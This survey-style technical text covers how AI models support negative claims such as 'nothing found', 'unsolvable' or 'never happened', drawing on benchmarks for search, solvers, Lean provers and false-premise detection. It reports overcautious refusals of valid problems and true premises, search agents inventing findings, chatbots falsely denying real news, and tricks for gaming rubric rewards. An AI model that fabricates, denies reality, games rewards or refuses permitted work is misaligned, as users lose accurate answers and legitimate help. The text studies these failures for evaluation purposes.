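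Judges often score replies against a *rubric*, a list of what a good reply should or shouldn't contain. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether rubrics still work as rewards when no honest answer of the requested kind exists. Each impossible task comes with a record of why nobody can honestly draw the requested conclusion, what evidence counts against it, and which statements a reply must include or avoid. The record also lists tricks that could win undeserved points, such as piling up citations. Because these records are judgments about evidence rather than proofs, an automatic audit tries to reach the same conclusion from the question and evidence alone.

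When a question demands yes or no but the evidence doesn't settle which is right, a rubric can penalize both answers. For example, a model that had searched an incomplete archive for the Tarnholt Kite Festival would lose points for saying "The first was in 1974" or "There was never such a festival". It would earn points for saying that the archive doesn't mention the festival and is incomplete.

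## Using search, solvers and proof checkers to establish a negative

A model with tools can gather evidence for a negative claim while answering, instead of relying on what it learned in training. It can search for the thing in question, pass a finite problem to a solver, or try to prove a statement in a proof assistant. But a search that finds nothing, an "unsatisfiable" result from a solver and a failed proof are easy to misread.

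### What an empty search is worth

An empty result is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found the thing if it were there, and that probability can vary greatly from one target to another. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) measured how often a vision model missed each of four targets in camera images. The model missed a blue office chair in 66.7% of the images where a person could see it, and a red stool in 62.5%, but it never missed an orange traffic cone. A robot that used the average miss rate, one in three, would stop looking for chairs too early.

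A text search's hit rate also depends on the query and the records. A village festival might appear only in a scanned newsletter in another language. An exact-phrase search, like the one Jung and Gonen used to filter invented names, would miss a variant such as "Tarnholt Kite Day". A looser query finds more variants but also more partial matches. In the camera test, asking for "the chair" instead of the blue office chair improved detection, but the model then accepted a different chair.

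Agents can also overlook what a search returns. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined the failures of eight search agents and found that only 22.8% were cases where the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) found that agents often left the right document unopened even when it was near the top of the results. So an agent that reports finding nothing may not have read the right page.

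A model can often strengthen a negative claim by searching for something related that is more completely recorded. A failed search for the Tarnholt Kite Festival is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, but national gazetteers list nearly every town. If none of them lists Tarnholt, the town and its festival probably don't exist. A developer can estimate a search's hit rate by running it on real things that are equally obscure. If it finds 45 of 50 small village festivals, the hit rate is about 90%.

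*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a formula that helps an agent decide when to stop. If the thing is there to be found with probability $p$, and each search would then find it with probability $s$, the probability that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$\frac{p\,s\,(1-s)^k}{1-p+p(1-s)^k}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $s = 0.5$, the first search has a 15% chance of success, the second 9% and the third 5%. The formula assumes independent searches, so it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps rewording one query for the same index. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) argues that agents should make more tool calls rather than decline early. *SearchAuditor* offers some support, since missing evidence explained 29–33% of failures in agents that searched little and 16–19% in those that searched most.

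### When the index lacks the answer

Most search tools always return the closest passages they have, relevant or not, so the agent has to notice when none of them answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, deleted every passage that contained the answer, and tested agents on 557 questions. They also tried a version of the tool that returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information.

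The table shows how often each agent abstained, averaged over two sets of questions. The "prompt instruction" was to answer "unknown" if the results contained no supporting evidence. The last column shows how often agents answered wrongly despite the "nothing found" message.

| Agent | Ordinary tool (%) | Prompt instruction (%) | "Nothing found" message (%) | Wrong despite the message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
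| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 47 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | not tested | 1 | 94 |

The message worked well for the Qwen models. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised Haiku's rate to 81%. A warning that the results might be irrelevant, shown above the usual passages, had almost no effect.

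Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. This can be reasonable because the questions do have answers, and Opus gave the right one about 45% of the time after the message. But it was wrong about as often, and a user could not tell which answers to trust. The scoring matched text automatically, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong. Replying that no such thing exists would be false here. A better reply would say that the index contains nothing on the question and label any answer as coming from memory.

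Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, behaved much worse. In 72% of its wrong replies after the message, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. Its training rewarded only correct answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained another 7-billion-parameter agent with this kind of reward, and it declined fewer than 2% of questions.

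In the main test, the tool sent the message only when the researchers knew that the answer was missing. A real tool has to detect this itself. When the researchers used a language model to judge the passages instead, the tool sent Qwen3-8B at least one such message on 61% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 71% in the other. It also did so on roughly a third of the questions that the index could answer.

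### When no answer exists

Searching can make a model less likely to recognize that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search. On average, with search, the models answered 68.8% of answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5%, but correctly abstained on 47.7% of unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

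Part of the reason may be that written denials are scarce. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when all the evidence they retrieved indicated this, and less than 20% of the time when none did. This comparison overstates the documents' effect if questions with well-known flaws are easier to recognize as unanswerable even without them. Adding ten synthetic documents per question to the collection that indicated there was no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Putting examples of good abstention in the prompt raised it by about 13 points but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two.

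*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that take two to five steps to answer, each with one impossible step. For example, a question might ask when the director of a particular film won a prize they never received. The model could run up to eight searches and had to identify the flaw. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, succeeded on 42.9% of questions, compared with 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.2% for GPT-5.4.

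Nine of the ten models did worse with search than without it, but the share of fabricated answers rose in only two models. The others more often used up their eight searches without giving a final reply, which Qwen3.6-27B did on 54.8% of questions. Prompting them for an answer at that point, which the researchers didn't do, might have recovered some correct replies. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, but it answered 72.7% of the questions as if they were sound.

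When the models declined, they gave the right reason 85–98% of the time. Even when a retrieved document exposed the flaw, models kept searching and then fabricated an answer 16–42% of the time. False premises were easier for every model than unknown answers or missing details, probably because a document can contradict a false premise directly.

### Saying what the search covered

Readers can't judge "I found nothing" unless they know where the model looked. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores agents by comparing their search logs with a list of places they should have checked. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether anyone had created a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie on a certain date, and it replied that nobody had. The page existed and was one of eleven items on the list, but the agent had never opened it. Two other models, which saw only the question and the reply,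 scored the reply 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. Developers who use a model to grade negative answers should therefore give it the search log as well.

A well-scoped reply about Tarnholt might be, "None of the national gazetteers I checked lists a town called Tarnholt, and they include nearly all towns. I also searched two English-language newspaper archives for 'kite festival' and 'kite day' and found nothing, though they could easily omit a small event." A reader who knows another spelling of the town's name can see that the search didn't include it.

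### Exhausting a tree of possibilities

In a finite problem, a model can check every case. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B to write its reasoning as a tree. For the Game of 24, the model lists several possible moves and marks each as a solution, a dead end or worth continuing. A program then copies each branch worth continuing into a separate context, where the model extends it. The process ends when a branch reaches 24 or no branches are left.

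The model solved all 100 solvable test problems and ended without a solution on 97 of 100 unsolvable ones. Three versions trained to reason in a single sequence solved 15–47% of the solvable problems and recognized none of the unsolvable ones. (One failed to finish in three cases, which looked like a refusal.)

A failed line of reasoning shows only that one attempt failed. Unless it lists every alternative, neither the model nor the reader can tell what it left out. A single line of reasoning can still be a proof if it covers every case, as the argument about four ones did. One of the sequential versions had learned to write out whole searches, but it still found false solutions to the unsolvable problems.

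An exhausted tree is a proof only if four conditions hold:

- The tree includes every legal move at every step, or leaves moves out only for a proven reason.
- Every calculation is correct.
- Every branch marked as a dead end really is one.
- The search stopped because nothing was left to try, and not because it reached a limit.

TSLM doesn't meet the first condition. Four numbers allow 36 first moves, since each of the six pairs has a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. The full tree has 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of moves, but Kim and colleagues keep only the first five moves at each step, which gives at most 125 sequences. The model can also break the rules. A worked example in the paper starts from 4, 5, 6 and 10 and reaches 24 as 9 + 15, but it has already used the 9 to make the 15 and never uses the 10.

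The 97 results are therefore strong evidence rather than proofs. The model solved all 100 solvable problems, so its success rate on similar problems is probably at least 97%. It solved only 91.5% of mazes up to four times the area of those in training, so exhausting the search tree there would be weaker evidence that no solution exists. To get a proof, a developer can have a program generate every legal move and do the arithmetic, and let the model choose only which branches to try first. A poor choice would then slow the search but not make it miss a solution.

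### Translating a question for a solver

A SAT or constraint solver can do a complete search for many types of problem, and can often rule out large groups of cases at once. The model must translate the user's question into formal constraints, and if it makes a mistake, a result of "unsatisfiable" can be correct for those constraints but not answer the question.

Suppose a user asks whether three one-hour talks fit in a room that is free from 9 to 12. They do, starting at 9, 10 and 11. But if the model translates "one at a time" as "each talk starts more than an hour after the previous one", the third talk has to start after 11 and can't finish by 12. The solver will correctly report that the constraints have no solution, and a proof checker will confirm it.

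When a language model translates a problem for a solver, adding a rule by mistake is more dangerous for negative claims than omitting one. If the model omits a rule from a scheduling problem, the solver may return a schedule that breaks it, and anyone can find the error by checking the schedule against the original question. If the model adds a rule, the solver may return no schedule, so there is nothing to check. However, if a version with fewer rules has no solution, the original can't have one either. A model that is unsure about a rule can therefore leave it out first. If the problem is still unsatisfiable, it has no solution whether or not the rule applies.

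Many solvers can also report a small set of constraints that conflict. The model can explain these to the user, who would notice if the translation had added one nobody asked for, such as a gap between the talks. Before trusting the translation, a developer can test it on a similar problem known to be solvable, such as two talks in two hours, and check that the solver finds a solution.

Translations into Lean can go wrong in the same way. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematical research into Lean, warns in its instructions that a statement about the wrong kind of number is not faithful even if Lean accepts it. For example, Lean can prove that no natural number satisfies $x + 5 = 3$, but the equation has the solution −2 if the user allows negative numbers.

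### Trying to prove a statement and its negation

When it is unclear whether a statement is true, a system can try to prove both the statement and its negation. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) describes ECP, a system that does this for problems that ask for an answer, such as a number. ECP guesses an answer, inserts it into the formal statement and looks for both proofs. If it proves the statement, it stops. If it proves the negation, it adds the guess to a list of failed answers and tries another. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) also tries to prove the negations of statements it has failed to prove.

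The negation has to cover the whole statement. The negation of "$n^2+n+41$ is prime for every $n$" is "for some $n$ it is not prime", which $n = 40$ proves. Negating only the part after the quantifier gives "for every $n$ it is not prime", which is also false. The instructions for *h1* (2026), another Lean prover, tell the model to put the entire theorem, including all its assumptions, inside the negation.

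This matters most when the assumptions contradict each other. No polynomial satisfies both equations in the earlier ill-posed problem, so Lean would accept a proof that every polynomial satisfying them has $f(1) = 10$, and also a proof that every such polynomial has $f(1) \ne 10$. Both statements are vacuously true. Negating the whole theorem avoids this pair of proofs, but the first proof could still mislead a user who thinks that $f$ exists. A system should therefore also try to prove that the assumptions contradict each other, which would certify that the problem is ill-posed.

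If the system proves neither the statement nor its negation, it has settled nothing. There may be no proof of either, or the proof may be too hard to find in the time allowed. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. The Riemann hypothesis went 167 years without being proved or refuted before it was proved in November 2026. The instructions for *h1* therefore forbid the model from ever switching to a disproof just because a proof seems hard.

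When a prover fails to either prove or refute a statement, that failure can make the statement more likely to be true. Suppose a prover can prove 30% of true statements and refute 90% of false ones, because counterexamples are often easier to find. It then fails on 70% of true statements and 10% of false ones. If a statement was equally likely to be true or false before the attempt, the failure raises the probability that it is true to 87.5%. A model that answered "this is false" because it couldn't find a proof would be wrong in seven out of eight such cases.

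## Checking that a model does not deny what is real or possible

Training that rewards negative claims can also make a model deny what is real or possible. When researchers finetuned one small model on false theorems alone, it stopped recognizing any true theorem as true. Models also make false denials without such training, and the best-known examples concern recent news.

### Denying recent events

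United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Within hours the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, that Maduro was still president as of late 2025, and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes the test.

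The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so *Wired* called the answer expected behaviour. The Tow Center disagreed, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search, though one retest can't rule out that OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT makes those decisions. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which can lead it to use less computation on an answer.

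Without searching, ChatGPT could not have known about the raid, but it could have said that its information ended in 2024. Perplexity's answer may have done more harm, since it gave people who had read accurate news a reason to distrust that news. A few days later, in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. The chatbot made a false claim about recent history and then insisted it was true.

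Most of the errors that the charity Full Fact recorded in 2026 involved accepting fakes or mislabelled footage, and a minority were false denials. Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. It also denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, but only while correcting a false quotation, so correcting one falsehood can introduce a false denial. Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers.

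### Why missing data turns into a denial

A model that denies an event because it learned nothing about it in training is making the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not on record as false. Wagner points out that developers build the same assumption into a system when they have it reject anything that gets a low confidence score.

If the training documents don't mention an older event that they would have covered heavily, such as a war between two large countries, it is often right to conclude that the event didn't happen. But documents can't mention an event that happened after they were written, so its absence from them isn't evidence against it. A model that doesn't account for this will tend to deny the biggest later events most confidently, because training documents usually cover events of that size.

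A model can greatly underestimate the probability that an event happened if it treats its training data as up to date. Suppose 90% of the events that users ask about are real, and the training data covers 99% of the real events that happened before its cutoff. By Bayes' rule, an event missing from the data would have a 0.08 probability of being real if the data were up to date. If half of the real events users ask about are too recent for the data, the correct probability is 0.82.

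The data may not end on a single date either. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that finds where a model's knowledge stops by asking about news events, allows for several partial cutoffs because different phases of training leave many models with different boundaries. People also keep writing about an event for years, so the training data covers its own last few months thinly.

A model should attach a date to a negative claim that could become false. For example, a model trained before 20 November 2026 and answering from memory might say that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis. That claim is now false, but it would still be true to say that nobody had proved the hypothesis by the time the model's training data ended.

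Searching helps only if the model believes the results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning after it found current news. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model noted that the articles were dated 2026 and suspected that they were satire or came from an alternate reality. It still gave the right name, and the post reports that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. One suggestion in the discussion was to teach models that search results will surprise them, as the news would surprise someone who had spent months in a cave.

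*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports over 14 days in February. On the questions about US and Canadian news, turning off search lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the chatbot. With search on, the chatbots made 1,497 errors in 12,600 answers. In 123 of these errors, or about 1% of all answers, a chatbot put its own reasoning or prior beliefs ahead of the evidence it had retrieved. The questions took the events for granted and gave the chatbots little opportunity to deny them, so the 1% figure is not a rate of false denial.

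### Overcaution in tests

The models that abstained most on PhantomBench's invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so Jung and Gonen suggest that part of their success may come from a general reluctance to answer. But many models abstained far more on invented names than on common real ones, so they were not refusing everything.

Of the 12 models, only GPT-6-Luna rejected any of the valid beam and disk problems in Yang and Wang's main set, and it rejected nearly half of them. It also solved few of them, so it may have been rejecting problems that were hard for it.

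In some tests, models are hardly ever overcautious. *RPCBench* (2026) used 400 pairs of recommendation requests, one sound and one with a false premise. Across 11 models, only 24 of 4,400 replies wrongly challenged a sound request, but the models missed about half of the false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in a small model that runs on users' devices. The model declined about one of 150 answerable questions and made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises.

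Models asked to judge a premise by itself can wrongly reject true ones. Wang and colleagues gave models single premises and allowed only the answers "true" and "false". Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, called 98% of the false premises false, but it also called 91% of the true ones false.

| Source | Model | False or impossible items caught (%) | True or valid items rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
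| *RPCBench* | Average of 11 models | 49 | 0.5 |
| *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* | Small on-device model | 31 | 0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B, no documents | 98 | 91 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 94 | 24 |
| Yang and Wang | GPT-6-Luna | 76 | 47 |
| Yang and Wang | Opus 5.5 | 100 | 0 |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest that models rarely challenge a premise while answering a question but challenge far too many when their task is to check premises. Wagner saw a similar change when a prompt told models to check premises. The models then challenged sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. The share of correct challenges tripled when Wagner used this prompt only on questions that a probe of the model's internal state had marked as suspect. A developer who adds a premise-checking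 step, or trains a model to perform one, should expect overcaution to appear first in that step.

Reasoning about retrieved documents can make a model reject more true premises. Given four retrieved passages, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 68% of the true premises in one of Wang and colleagues' sets, but only 53% when it also reasoned before answering. They conclude that models reject premises they can't verify. This amounts to treating a few passages as a complete record. The test probably contributed to this by permitting only two answers, which left a model no way to say that it couldn't verify a premise.

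### How often "unsolvable" is right

Unsolvable problems and false premises are probably much rarer in real use than in tests, so a model with good test scores can still be unreliable.

After reinforcement learning on puzzles and competition problems, Qwen3-4B detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems. Its developers did not separately report how often it called solvable problems unsolvable. If that rate were 5%, then among 10,000 problems, half of them unsolvable, the model would make 4,375 correct declarations of "unsolvable" and 250 false ones, so about 95% would be right. At the same rates, if only 2% of the problems were unsolvable, it would make 175 correct declarations and 490 false ones, so only about 26% would be right.

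In general, if a share $b$ of problems is unsolvable, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false denial rate, the share of declarations that are right is

$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

This is the *precision* of the declarations. *Judge Before Answer* (2025), a benchmark of false premises in questions about images, includes the equivalent measure for judgments that a premise is false. The table keeps the detection rate at 87.5%, and its middle row uses the share of real user questions in which Wang and colleagues found a false premise.

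| Share of problems that are unsolvable | $f$ = 5% | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 13% | 72% | 93% | 99% |
| 2% | 26% | 64% | 95% |

When unsolvable problems are rare, detecting more of them hardly helps. Perfect detection would raise the 26% figure only to 29%, whereas reducing false denials from 5% to 1% would raise it to 64%.

The calculation assumes that both error rates stay the same outside the test. They could easily rise, because a model trained on equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems may learn to answer as if half of all problems were unsolvable. Users' problems may also be harder than the test problems, and a model may be more likely to call a hard problem unsolvable.

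### What a false "impossible" costs

If a model gives a wrong solution, the user can often discover the error by checking it. If the model wrongly says that something is impossible, the user has nothing to check except the model's argument, if it gave one, and may give up. An engineer might abandon a sound design, or a programmer might drop a feature that needed only one more day of work.

A well-known example of such a mistaken belief comes from mathematics. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he conjectured no method could multiply two $n$-digit numbers in substantially fewer than about $n^2$ steps, the number that the school method takes. Within about a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a method that takes about $n^{1.58}$. Because Kolmogorov had presented his claim as a conjecture, Karatsuba had a reason to test it. A model that restated the conjecture as "this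 is impossible" would have removed that reason. Until October 2026 the exponential-time hypothesis could lead to a similar mistake, since a model could cite it as proof that no fast algorithm for 3-SAT existed.

When a problem is open, the model should say that nobody had found a solution or an impossibility proof as of a given date, and when a task is hard, it should say that its own attempts failed. Either reply lets the user know that more work might succeed.

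As with a confidence target, how sure a model should be before it says "impossible" depends on how much harm each wrong reply would do. If a false "impossible" does nine times as much harm as replying "I found no solution" to a task that really is impossible, the model should be at least 90% sure.

### An acceptance test

A developer can run the following test before releasing a model trained to give negative answers. Comparing the results with those of the same model before this training will show which errors the training introduced.

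1. Measure both error rates on twins. If the valid and impossible versions are closely matched, also count the pairs in which the model gets both right, because a model that rejects everything and a model that rejects nothing both score zero. In *RPCBench*, the models got both right in 49% of pairs. Record missing answers separately. Gemini 4 Argon rejected three of Yang and Wang's 20 impossible beams and returned no answer for 15, so counting missing answers as rejections would have raised its score from 3 to 18.

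2. Break the results down by difficulty. On one set of beams, Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six that were 0.03% past collapse and all six that were 0.1% past it, which an average would hide. The valid problems should include some that the model can't solve, since those tempt it to answer "impossible". Questions about existence should similarly include real things that are rarely mentioned. Jung and Gonen's rare names appear at most 15 times in the Dolma collection, and their common ones at least 500 times.

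3. Test subjects and languages that the training left out. Finetuning one model to abstain on factual questions made it abstain on most school mathematics too. Jung and Gonen expect searches in languages other than English to find fewer traces of real things, which could make models abstain more. Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy on news questions was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. This part of the test should also include events from after the training data ends, with search on and off, and false versions of the same events. The four chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on altered news questions scored 88–96% on ordinary ones and 19–70% on the altered ones.

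4. Repeat the test with several prompts. At a minimum, use an ordinary request, a direct question about whether the thing exists or is possible, and an instruction to look for flaws first. Report the worst false denial rate as well as the average, because users will not all choose the developer's favourite wording.

5. Score abstentions and negative claims separately. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters answered "not enough information" on 59 of 105 claims that the reference verdicts called supported. That may be overcautious, but none of the 59 answers denied the claim. In one case the model explained that the passages did not name the two men in the claim, which would be a fair reply if they didn't. Separate thresholds can help too. Wagner set limits on two errors, answering unanswerable questions and giving wrong answers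 to answerable ones. With a threshold for each, a model with 8 billion parameters met both limits and kept 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% when it used a single confidence threshold.

6. Check the reason given for each negative claim. A program can check a certificate. For a claim about the world, compare the reason with the search log, because "no credible reports" is a false reason if the model never searched. Count a correct verdict with a wrong reason as a failure, since the same reasoning could deny something real next time.

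The pass mark should depend on the expected share of impossible problems and how much harm a false denial does. Suppose 2% of users' problems are impossible, the model detects 87.5% of them, and at least 90% of its denials have to be right. The model can then wrongly deny at most about 0.2% of valid problems. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 valid problems with no false denials. The three models with the best record in Yang and Wang's study rejected none of 70 valid problems, which is compatible with a false denial rate of about 4%. At that rate, if 2% of problems were impossible, only about a third of their denials would be right.
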